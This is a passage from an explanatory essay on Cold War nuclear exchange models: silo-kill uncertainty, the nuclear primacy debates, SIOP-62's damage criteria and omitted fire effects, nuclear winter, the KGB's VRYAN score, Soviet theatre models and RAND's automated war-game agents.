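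Bunn and Tsipis explained the danger with dice. The average of 2,000 rolls is very predictable, and so is the average of 2,000 independent misses. But if all the warheads share an error, the attack is a single roll. They calculated that a bias below about 100 metres would make almost no difference, and that larger ones "cannot realistically be discounted". Their results for two warheads per silo, with no bias and with a bias of about 280 metres, were:

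| Assumptions | Silos destroyed, no bias | Silos destroyed, 280 m bias |
|---|---|---|
| All missiles work | 86% | 63% |
| 75% of missiles work | 72% | 50% |
| 75% work, with light fratricide | 65% | 45% |
| As above, and every other input turns out badly for the attacker | 45% | 31% |

The bottom row shows a bad case, not a forecast. Bunn and Tsipis accepted that the inputs were unlikely to all go wrong at once, and concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the force. They called the habit of quoting a single two-digit figure "grotesquely misleading".

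In the bad case, a third wave of warheads raised the share of silos destroyed only from 45 to 57 per cent, so the Soviet Union would have used 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. The MX, a new American missile with ten warheads, was a much more efficient target. If the United States put 100 of them in the old silos, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 American ones even under unfavourable conditions. Exchange models often report the ratio of warheads used to warheads destroyed, and a planner who looks only at that ratio might conclude that the attack on the MX was a success. It would still leave 230 warheads in the MX silos, as well as all those on submarines and bombers.

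Even if the silo formula had predicted that a Soviet attack would destroy every American silo, the attack would not have disarmed the United States, because land-based missiles made up only a quarter of its strategic forces. Submarines at sea were out of reach, and the bombers and silos were hard to destroy in the same attack. Soviet missiles fired from submarines could reach the airfields before the alert bombers took off, but they were too inaccurate to destroy silos. The missiles that could destroy silos would arrive more than 15 minutes later, by which time a president would know that nuclear weapons were exploding on American soil.

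In *Observations on the Impact of Uncertainty in Strategic Analysis*, Sienkiewicz argues that caution requires attackers and defenders to make opposite assumptions. A defender unsure how accurate the enemy's missiles are should assume they are very accurate, while an attacker unsure about its own should assume they are not. American officials had worked out a cautious defender's estimate, and the public debate treated it as if a Soviet planner could rely on it. If an attacker's staff or software took the victim's worst-case figures as a forecast, the same confusion could make a war look winnable. Sienkiewicz also thought that people generally understood the effects of uncertainty poorly, and he counted the behaviour of national leaders among the unknowns, along with the technical characteristics of weapons.

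Bunn and Tsipis expected the attacker's doubts to fade as missiles became more accurate. They calculated that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 per cent of the Minutemen, even with some fratricide and bad luck. An error of 10 or 20 per cent hardly matters when a weapon is much more accurate than it needs to be.

### Lieber and Press on Russia

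The United States reached that level of accuracy first. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the United States opened a window of vulnerability for Soviet and Chinese silos when it deployed the MX in 1986 and the submarine-launched Trident II in 1990. The Soviet Union and China responded by putting many of their long-range missiles on mobile launchers. Russia's forces decayed after the Soviet Union collapsed.

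In *The End of MAD?* (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction), Lieber and Press (2006) used what they called a simple nuclear exchange model. They concluded that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia or China in a first strike. Their claim used the strictest form of the disarming test. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a response on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, stressed that Lieber and Press meant "literally every single one" of Russia's strategic launchers, and granted that the argument "looks convincing at first".

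Their modelled attack sent 2,890 American nuclear weapons against 799 Russian targets, an average of 3.6 per target. It came as a surprise while Russian forces were at peacetime readiness, with submarines in port, mobile missiles in their garrisons and bombers concentrated at a few bases. They also assumed that Russia could not launch its missiles before the first American warheads arrived.

In the shorter 2006 essay that Krepon cites, Lieber and Press reported sensitivity tests, which repeat a calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes. They found that the attack would still destroy the whole Russian strategic arsenal if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder.

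This confidence depends heavily on the number of warheads per target. In the fictional attack on 400 silos, using four independent warheads per silo instead of two would cut the expected number of surviving missiles from ten to about a quarter of one. The chance that none survived would rise from 1 in 20,000 to nearly 4 in 5. But if the CEP were twice as large as the staff believed, the four-warhead attack would leave about 37 missiles. Extra warheads protect an attacker much better against random failures than against a mistake that affects all of them. Sensitivity tests help with this only if they cover the plausible mistakes, including several at once.

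James Wirtz, a scholar at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that the assumptions about surprise had determined the result before the calculation began. His criticism appeared in an exchange of letters that Lantis, Sauer and colleagues published as *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007). An analyst who assumes that Russia cannot launch its missiles in time has already assumed that Russia will not retaliate with them. If Lieber and Press had given Russia the same advantages, Wirtz wrote, they would have found Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. He also thought the scenario politically unlikely. A US president would have little reason to attack in calm times. He might have a reason in a crisis, but Russia would then send its submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons.

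Lieber and Press answered part of this criticism well. Wirtz had accused them of assuming that American weapons would work perfectly, and they pointed out that they had also tested lower accuracy and reliability. He had also claimed that the attack would use up nearly all of the American arsenal and leave the United States behind Britain, France or China. They replied that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would remain available at once and more than 1,000 within days.

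They were less convincing on surprise, since their own article had stated that an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail". In their model, the attack's success therefore depended on whether a few submarines and missile trucks had left their bases, which matters much more than a 20 per cent change in accuracy. They replied that great powers do not usually choose to stay vulnerable, that Russia remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and that its dispersed forces might become easier to find. These are reasons for Russia to worry, and as Krepon observed, it later rebuilt its forces, but they do not show that an American president could count on surprise.

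Other critics disputed the inputs. The Russian analyst Safranchuk (2006) reported the view in Moscow that claims of American primacy exaggerated how far Russia's arsenal and early-warning system had decayed. Running a model cannot settle that dispute, because the condition of Russia's radars is one of the inputs.

Lieber and Press replied that none of their critics had questioned the finding that a disarming strike was possible, only its implications. That is a generous reading of Wirtz, but it points to a disagreement about how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. Tom Sauer, another critic, believed that one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon was enough, because no American interest was worth the certain loss of a major city. Wirtz thought that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter almost anyone. He cited an estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed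 to kill as many Americans as possible, would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people. If the original arsenal had thousands of warheads, an attack that left 100 would look very successful when measured by weapons destroyed.

Lieber and Press answered with historical examples. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 took gambles and lost far more than one city. In the 1950s, the United States planned to launch an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent. Its leaders thought they could probably avoid retaliation against the American homeland but were never sure. They gave up the plan only when they concluded that part of the Soviet force would probably survive and destroy several American cities.

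The examples from the world wars are weaker evidence than they look, because few of those leaders expected the losses they suffered. They show that governments misjudge risks, not that they knowingly accept them. The case from the 1950s is better evidence, since American leaders knew that retaliation was possible. If Sauer is right, a somewhat too favourable estimate does little harm, because no leader would attack unless the chance of retaliation were practically zero. If Lieber and Press are right, leaders have been willing to plan attacks that would only probably prevent retaliation. In that case, the difference between ten survivors and none, or between a sound estimate and an overly favourable one, could decide whether they attack.

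### Wu on China

In *Living with Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang (2020) used a similar method, a simplified exchange model, to test whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured".

Wu largely agrees with Lieber and Press on the central fact but draws a different conclusion from it. They thought that China could not have made itself much safer by putting its small force on alert in 2006, and they expected it to react to its weakness. Many Western strategists hold that a state must be certain of its ability to retaliate, but Wu's study suggests that China's own standard for effective deterrence was very low. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of one of his seminars, attributes this low standard to a Chinese nuclear philosophy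 that relies on the taboo against nuclear use and puts political control of the weapons ahead of their survival.

In an earlier paper, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu called the mechanism "first strike uncertainty". To deter an attack, China had to leave its enemy with enough doubt about whether it could destroy all of China's missiles, but China did not have to be sure that they would survive. China has since enlarged its forces, so the results for 2010 do not describe the present balance. According to a notice of his talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu thought China's prospects in the competition between offence and defence were mixed, but considered it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

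No nuclear power attacked China in those years, which is consistent with Wu's account, but this is weak evidence because the Soviet Union and the United States had many other reasons not to attack. Wu is right, though, that a small arsenal depends on the attacker's doubt that it can destroy every missile. If the whole force is ten missiles in silos, and each has a 2.4 per cent chance of surviving two independent warheads, the attacker has about a 78 per cent chance of destroying them all. The sum in the first section favoured war only above 99 per cent, so the attacker should hold back. Suppose its staff then assigns four warheads to each silo and again treats them as independent. The calculated chance of destroying every missile rises to about 99.4 per cent, and the same sum now favours war. If the CEP were twice as large as the staff believed, the true chance would be about 38 per cent.

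## What did American nuclear war plans leave out?

American planners left whole effects of nuclear weapons out of their calculations. Such an omission is harder to notice than a wrong estimate of missile accuracy, because a model's output doesn't show that an effect is missing. Declassified records, many of them still heavily censored, document several of these choices from 1960 onwards. Some made an attack look weaker than it would have been, some made a war look less harmful, and the omission of fire did both.

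### SIOP-62 and its damage requirements

The United States completed its first comprehensive nuclear war plan in December 1960 and put it into effect the following April. It was called SIOP-62, short for the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962. The historian William Burr published many of the surviving documents in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004). Under the plan, if the United States struck first with all its forces, it would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If it retaliated with only the bombers and missiles on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons to 725 targets.

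These numbers came partly from requirements that senior officers set before the staff assigned any weapons. Parts of the policy paper behind the plan remain secret, but Burr reads it as requiring a 90 per cent probability of achieving each of three goals: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to military and government headquarters, and destruction of half the floor space of urban industry. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the plan's goal for 202 aim points was 97 per cent.

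Each step towards certainty costs more weapons than the last. If one weapon has a probability *P* of doing the required damage, and weapons fail independently, the number needed to reach a damage expectancy *D* is

*n* = log(1 − *D*) / log(1 − *P*).

If *P*, the chance that one weapon destroys its target, is 0.5, a 70 per cent chance of destroying a target requires an average of 1.7 weapons, a 90 per cent chance requires 3.3 and a 99 per cent chance requires 6.6. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave almost exactly these ratios in February 1961, when he told the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the forces needed and raising it to 99 per cent would double them.

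The plan also set a demanding standard for damage. McNamara asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had wrecked with one 22-kiloton bomb. The staff answered three, of 80 kilotons each. In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Burke wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to make sure the plan destroyed targets "once instead of several times". He added that photographs of what the staff called moderate damage looked "pretty severe".

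The staff also counted no damage from weapons that missed their targets, though Burke pointed out that these would still "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". More weapons could arrive than the plan needed. Suppose planners send four bombers at one target, and each has an even chance of getting through. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will arrive, which meets the requirement. But on average two will arrive, and the second will explode even if the plan doesn't need it. McNamara noticed this and expected "fantastic" levels of fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after an explosion.

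The plan also left out politics. It treated the communist countries as a single enemy, and planners intended it to be carried out as a whole. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Burr retells, the Marine Corps commandant David Shoup asked whether the United States could spare China if China was not fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the targeting staff, replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". A calculation that treats all communist countries as one enemy cannot show what a president would gain by sparing a neutral China.

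### Kistiakowsky's review

In November 1960, President Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the plan at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he reported that the staff was following its orders and that the plan should go into effect, but he was much less convinced that it was objective. The briefers had stressed their computers and a points system for the military worth of each target. But so many steps rested on judgement that, to Kistiakowsky and his two colleagues, the machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". For two important parts of the plan, the staff ran the calculation and then redid the work by judgement. A Navy inquiry in October had found that Strategic Air Command used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting,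 although its computing power had been one of the main arguments for putting the planners there.

Kistiakowsky thought these faults did little harm while the United States had weapons to spare. He worried that when the staff planned for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack, the same procedures could assign weapons inefficiently and understate what they would achieve. The plans would then produce "evidence" (his quotation marks) that American forces were inadequate. This error is the opposite of wrongly predicting victory. Strict criteria and uncounted misses made each weapon look less destructive than it was, and the obvious remedy was to ask for more weapons.

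A study by the Defense Atomic Support Agency defended the plan on technical grounds, concluding that the alert force met the required damage to industry without greatly exceeding it. But the study judged the plan by the same criteria the critics objected to, and it examined single weapons although the plan often assigned several to a target. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frightened the devil out of me", but he had only weeks left in office. The requirements remained high after he left. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review from June 1964 in which the figure for the most important nuclear targets was 95 per cent.

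### The missing fires

Kistiakowsky also told Eisenhower that the staff measured damage by blast alone. A nuclear explosion gives off enough heat to ignite paper, wood and furnishings far away, and the separate fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, that burns a whole district. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asks why American planners predicted blast damage for half a century but never systematically included fire damage.

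The omitted fire damage was large. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises Eden's example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck. Eden calls it a "very conservative estimate" that fire would double the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, which would mean four to 25 times the area.

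Officials had been warned about firestorms. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, told the government to expect a firestorm as far as four miles from a five-megaton explosion. In December 1960, Burke wrote that many firestorms were "certain". Thomas Gates, McNamara's predecessor, had Power informed that counting only blast damage may have made weapons requirements unrealistically high. The targeting staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms were not a special feature of nuclear explosions and "may or may not occur". It cited Nagasaki as a city where none had occurred, which Eden disputes.

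Her explanation is organisational. The Air Force entered the nuclear age with a doctrine of precision bombing, under which analysts asked what an explosion would do to a particular building. They rated numerically how well different structures resisted blast, and designed later tests to improve those ratings. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, engineers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could film what the blast did to it. Each test improved predictions of blast but added almost nothing about fire, so fire came to look unpredictable by comparison. The Belfer Center's *Whole World on Fire*, an abstract of the book, adds that experts outside the military reinforced the imbalance.

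Planners came close to including fire damage. In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage, and Brode's group then developed a method that planners could use. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the targeting staff, ended the research. He told Eden, "Fire is gravy," meaning that it only added to the destruction and nobody needed to measure it.

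The physicist Peter Zimmerman gave the technical reply in *Whole World on Fire* (2005), a review with the same title as the book. He wrote that nobody had reliable ways to calculate mass fires until the 1980s, so earlier planners had nothing to put in their tables. He also accused Eden of exaggerating the importance of fire by choosing explosions at ground level, where blast reaches less far. He said that a competent planner would explode the weapon in the air, and that blast destroyed a much larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. He saw inertia among poorly paid people working in secret rather than a conspiracy.

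His point about calculation is fair for 1960, but it doesn't explain Colley's decision thirty years later. His point about burst height is weaker than it looks, because the Navy's inquiry found that the SIOP-62 planners assumed "all surface bursts", which he thought no skilled planner would choose. As for conspiracy, an explanation based on routines and habits of thought is closer to his own account than he acknowledged.

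The larger problem with the technical reply is that planners used the same blast figures to plan the destruction of targets and to estimate deaths. Colley's remark makes sense for the first purpose, because an officer who must be sure of destroying a factory shouldn't rely on a fire that rain might prevent. It doesn't justify using the blast figures to estimate deaths, since that assumes nothing burns, which is about the least likely outcome of an attack on a city.

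By leaving out fire, planners underestimated the destruction a nuclear war would cause, and so the harm that would come with any victory. Kaplan reported an official estimate that the full SIOP-62 attack would kill 285 million people, and Burr warns that such estimates were probably far too low because the planners neglected fire. Planners who used the same method for Soviet warheads would also undercount the American dead, which would make the loss test easier to pass. Leaving out fire would affect the disarming test much less, since a fire overhead presumably does little to a missile in a concrete silo.

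### Climate and food

Burning cities also produce soot. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but if the heat of the fires carries it into the stratosphere, above the weather, it can block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and reducing harvests in countries that no weapon has hit. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a successful American first strike could therefore threaten American survival, even if the Soviet Union barely retaliated. Scientists later called this "self-assured destruction".

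In the example of States A and B, A lost eight million people to the ten warheads that got through, which was within the limit of 20 million. If soot from B's cities ruined A's harvests and another 15 million people starved, A's losses would rise to 23 million and it would fail the loss test. Those 15 million would still have starved if A had destroyed all 200 of B's warheads and passed the disarming test.

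Researchers don't know how likely such a famine would be. Congress ordered a review of the evidence, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four wars for future studies to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the wars' outcomes. It examined each step from explosions through fires, smoke and cooling to crops and trade, and found that every step added uncertainty. An estimate that was off by a factor of two at each of four steps, always in the same direction, would end up off by a factor of 16.

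Some of the largest gaps concern fire. Researchers know little about how much burnable material modern cities contain, or how rubble burns. Blast may put out some fires and start others. The committee also criticised older studies of nuclear winter. Many assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist now, and some assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, when the committee thought about half was more realistic. Correcting these assumptions would reduce the estimated cooling. But the committee expected cooling and changes in rainfall to cut crop yields and livestock production, so a model that leaves out climate still tends to underestimate the harm a war would do.

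Overall, the committee found that there had been too little modelling and too little comprehensive testing of models. Available models of weapons' effects relied on oversimplified physics, and the committee called for three-dimensional ones that could represent cities and hills. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, published in Arms Control Today, Ross (2025) adds a more specific criticism, drawn from Academies reports published since 2023. More than sixty years after Burke's memorandum, Defense Department assessments still covered only "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout.

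Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the earth, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross finds that university researchers mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike available. That is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but it does not settle how high smoke would rise, and the Academies' committee agreed with the laboratory scientists that the uncertainties are large. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

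The Academies' study also leaves out a major effect, radioactive fallout, which its terms of reference excluded. A planner who added the effects the study does cover to a blast estimate would still not have counted all the harm from a war.

### What presidents heard

Besides the targeting staff's tables, the White House had estimates from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret group under the National Security Council. From 1955, the group studied what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) contains the summaries that the government has released. The subcommittee counted much of what the target planners ignored. In its 1958 report, it estimated that fires would burn 169,000 square miles of the United States, fallout would cover up to half the country, and survivors would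 die of exposure and hunger.

The same group helped create SIOP-62. In 1959 Eisenhower had it compare three target sets, and it concluded that attacking a mix of military and urban-industrial targets would leave the United States in a position "from which to ultimately prevail". Official policy defined prevailing as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight. The study warned that this would become "questionable" in the early 1960s, once the Soviet Union had a long-range missile force. According to the Archive, the optimistic conclusion became the premise of the war plan, while the warning had much less influence.

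President Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It described a Soviet surprise attack in 1963 and the American reply:

- The attack killed between 48 and 71 million Americans, and more died over the following year.
- After a month, 67 million people were dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.
- The destruction was so vast that it would "practically defy accurate assessment".

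It was perhaps after this meeting that Kennedy said to his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race."

The subcommittee's 1962 report described a war in Vietnam that grew into a general war in 1965, with one version in which the Soviet Union struck first and another in which the United States did. Millions died on both sides in both versions, but the subcommittee still concluded that "the net balance" would favour the United States. A year later, the subcommittee examined possible wars between 1964 and 1968 and found that neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two powers had reached a nuclear stalemate and that striking first no longer offered an advantage.

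These reports covered overlapping years, and the released summaries do not explain why the verdict changed. The growth of Soviet forces probably explains some of the change, but the wording also shifted from comparing the two sides to describing what each would suffer. The 1962 conclusion is a form of the recovery test, so the deaths were calculated but did not count against the verdict.

The target planners never included fires in their calculations. Sensitivity tests like those Lieber and Press ran would not have revealed this omission, because such tests vary only the inputs a model already has. People outside the targeting staff had to point it out, and the staff rejected their advice.

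No AI system was involved in this planning, and people did most of the targeting by hand, so the history doesn't show how often AI would leave something out. An AI system trained on the old blast tables could also omit fire damage, but one built to simulate mass fires, which McDonnell and colleagues list among the possible uses of AI, could help to correct the omission. There is also no sign that leaving out fire persuaded a president that a nuclear war was worth fighting. The subcommittee's summaries seldom mention fire either, and Kennedy still judged in 1963 that neither side could win.

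## What happened when Cold War computers judged the nuclear balance?

In 1960 Kistiakowsky found that computers mattered little to the American war plan. By the late 1970s the KGB was telling Soviet leaders that it could not assess the balance with the United States without a computer. Soviet military analysts were meanwhile modelling a nuclear war in Europe, and in 1980 RAND began work on a program that would play both superpowers. People wrote the rules of these programs by hand, so they were very different from most current AI, but they took over judgements that staffs had previously made.

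### The KGB's score for Soviet strength

Most of what outsiders know about the KGB's program comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government released in censored form in 2015. The KGB called the program VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The shorter name RYAN usually refers to the KGB's worldwide search for signs of an American attack, which began in 1981.

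The KGB developed the program in the mid-1970s to measure the correlation of forces. Its database reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data with help from economists and military experts. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

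The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as a critical threshold. Some in the KGB expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results monthly.

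A simplified version shows how much such a score depends on its weights. Suppose the Soviet economy is 40 per cent as large as the American one and the two countries' nuclear forces are equal. If *w* is the weight given to the economy, the Soviet score is

40*w* + 100(1 − *w*).

If the economy gets half the weight, the Soviet Union scores 70 and has the margin its experts wanted. Raising that weight to nine-tenths lowers the score to 46, close to the critical threshold, even though the facts are the same. The real weights remain secret, but a model based on the factors that decided a six-year war of production could easily give the economy too much weight in a nuclear war that might last a few days.

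Because the scale was relative, the score could also fall without the Soviet Union losing anything. If American power grew by 12.5 per cent and Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 45 would fall to 40.

The score came closest to the recovery test of winning, since it compared the two countries' overall strength, but it did not match any of the four tests. The KGB used it to warn of a disarming strike, whose success depends on how many weapons survive. The Advisory Board thought the Soviet Union had good reason to worry about survival, because its bombers were not on alert and only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were at sea. American simulations that approximated the KGB's program suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime aims.

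A quarter of 6,100 warheads is about 1,500. An American attack that left the Soviet Union able to deliver that many would have failed the disarming test badly, and the United States would have been very unlikely to pass a loss test either. The result looked like a Soviet defeat only because the standard was the Soviet Union's own list of targets.

### Why a low score was dangerous

The program's results suggested that the United States might think it could win a nuclear war, not that the Soviet Union could win one. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it had decisive overall superiority. The program could estimate how close the United States was to that superiority, but it could not test the assumption.

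A government that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first, even if it thinks the war will be terrible. In the earlier calculation, success was worth 0 and disaster −1,000, and fighting made sense only if the chance of success was above 99 per cent. Suppose the government now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that, if it holds back, the enemy will attack, which would also be worth −1,000. If holding back is worth 0 when no attack comes, its expected value is −500, so fighting looks better whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

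Soviet doctrine made this worse. Military writings consistently held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in exercises Soviet forces regularly pre-empted an imminent NATO strike. According to the Board, if the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks.

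There is much less evidence that anyone acted on the score. The program apparently had no link to military operational plans, and the Board found no sign that the Politburo based contingency plans on it. The Board suspected that a supposedly scientific measure of the balance would appeal to Soviet leaders, because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That is a reasonable guess about their attitudes, but it doesn't show that the score changed a decision.

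### How close was war in 1983?

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He ordered the KGB to make intelligence about a possible nuclear attack its first priority. Many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of his views, but headquarters broadly agreed with the premise behind the order, that the Americans might strike if they became markedly stronger. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) describes a war scare that was largely hidden at first and became more visible in 1983.

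In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of unusual activity but did not respond. The Board thought this was the right choice, but said the officers had made it from "instinct, not informed guidance".

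American intelligence agencies twice concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board rejected such firm conclusions. It believed the Soviet leaders' fear was real and that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also said the agencies should have set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, with its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, dismissing a genuine fear of attack could have led the United States to take steps that raised the risk of war.

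Historians still disagree about whether the war scare was real. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to have the Board's review released, took the review as proof that the scare was real, a conclusion the CIA's monograph had already reached. But the Archive also quotes a description of the debate as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former Chief of the General Staff, said in an interview summarised by The Black Vault that war was never imminent between 1970 and 1987. He added that each side had badly misread the other's intentions, which made accidental strikes more likely.

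These views conflict less than they seem to, because leaders can fear an attack without being about to launch one. There is strong evidence that some Soviet leaders were afraid, including secret speeches, orders to intelligence officers and changes in the readiness of forces. The evidence that they nearly fired is much weaker, and the Board itself called its account a "plausible interpretation" based on incomplete evidence. Even the KGB's program, whose estimates were pessimistic, gave a score above the critical threshold in 1984.

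### Tsygichko's models of war in Europe

Soviet military analysts produced a different kind of bad news. From 1967 to 1977, Vitalii Tsygichko, a former artillery colonel, headed a department that modelled warfare in Europe and other theatres. It was part of a research institute serving the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body. Tsygichko described the department's work in interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon.

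In 1972 and 1973, the institute modelled the Soviet plan to hit every NATO airfield with a nuclear weapon, taking into account the wind, which in Europe mostly blows east. It found that the strikes would cause extremely high levels of contamination, with the worst effects on the Warsaw Pact itself and its supply areas in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The institute and the General Staff's operations directorate then spent six months validating the model and confirmed the result.

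The analysts also asked how much nuclear use an army could withstand. Their models predicted that if each side used 15 to 20 per cent of its nuclear weapons at the level of a front, a Soviet formation of several armies, the destruction would end the war at that level. They then lowered the share in steps from 20 to 2 per cent, looking for an amount that would let the front keep fighting. Even at 2 per cent, all movement stopped for two days while the surviving commanders worked out what they had left, and it was doubtful that the front could resume operations.

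Tsygichko briefed Viktor Kulikov, the Chief of the General Staff, in 1973. By Tsygichko's account, Kulikov ordered him to change his conclusions or be forced into retirement. He refused and kept his job, but the General Staff classified the findings so highly that few officers saw them. General Makhmut Gareev challenged the findings with his own calculations, in which losses were small enough for operations to continue after each phase of the war.

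Field commanders therefore trained for a war that was impossible according to the models. Exercise maps showed neat, balloon-shaped areas of contamination that an army could drive around, and commanders spoke of attacking "to the thunder of nuclear strikes". Tsygichko thought Kulikov and his generals knew he was right. But according to Marxist-Leninist theory, victory was possible even in a nuclear war, and admitting otherwise would have threatened military budgets, arms factories and thousands of officers' posts.

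The General Staff also had no working definition of victory in a nuclear war. According to Tsygichko, its officers hoped to rebuild the state from some pocket of civilisation that survived, perhaps in Siberia. They concentrated on how much destruction the Soviet Union could inflict on the enemy rather than how much it would suffer.

An earlier episode resembles the KGB's mistake more closely. Between 1964 and 1966, the General Staff tested missile silos against large ground-level explosions and found that a blast within a kilometre would usually disable the missile. Tsygichko also had data on silos from nuclear explosions before the 1963 test ban, which was better evidence than Bunn and Tsipis thought anyone had. Soviet planners assumed that American analysts "were not stupid" and had reached the same result. Satellite pictures showed American silos close together, with little overhead protection.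 The planners concluded that the United States did not expect its missiles to survive an attack and so must intend to fire them first.

That conclusion depended on a guess about what the Americans believed. American analysts spent years in the 1970s arguing about how many Minuteman silos would survive a Soviet attack, which suggests that many expected a good number to survive. Soviet planners had inferred something doubtful about American intentions from sound engineering data. In response, the General Staff adopted a doctrine of launching its missiles as soon as it was clear that American missiles were on their way, although Soviet missiles at the time took too long to launch for this to work.

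Tsygichko's account needs some caution. He was recalling events from about 17 years earlier, he had left the army because he thought his superiors were suppressing his department's best work, and his account reflects well on him. The main record is Hines's notes, not transcripts. Hines and colleagues warn that many Soviet interviewees were uncomfortable and that the record varies in detail. Tsygichko's own statements about who understood the danger also differ slightly. In one interview he said that Kulikov fully grasped the consequences of nuclear use. A week later he said that the Chief of the General Staff, whom he did not name, had "some idea" of them.

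Other testimony supports parts of his account. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior operations planner, confirmed that the Politburo left military matters to the Defence Ministry, and serving officers spoke highly of Tsygichko's work. Danilevich also said that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had a visceral fear of nuclear weapons being used. According to History News Network, a Soviet general who was present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to press a launch button and wanted the defence minister to confirm that it was an exercise. Nobody else in these accounts describes the meeting with Kulikov, so the story of the order to change the findings depends mainly on Tsygichko.

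### RAND's Red and Blue agents

The RAND Strategy Assessment Center set out to automate the war game, in which teams of people play the two sides. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) describes the first version, which came out of a nine-month demonstration for the Defense Department. A Red agent played the Soviet Union, a Blue agent played the United States, and a third agent made decisions for other countries. A separate program calculated the results of battles. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, explain that the agents followed rules of thumb and that replacing human teams let analysts play through many scenarios.

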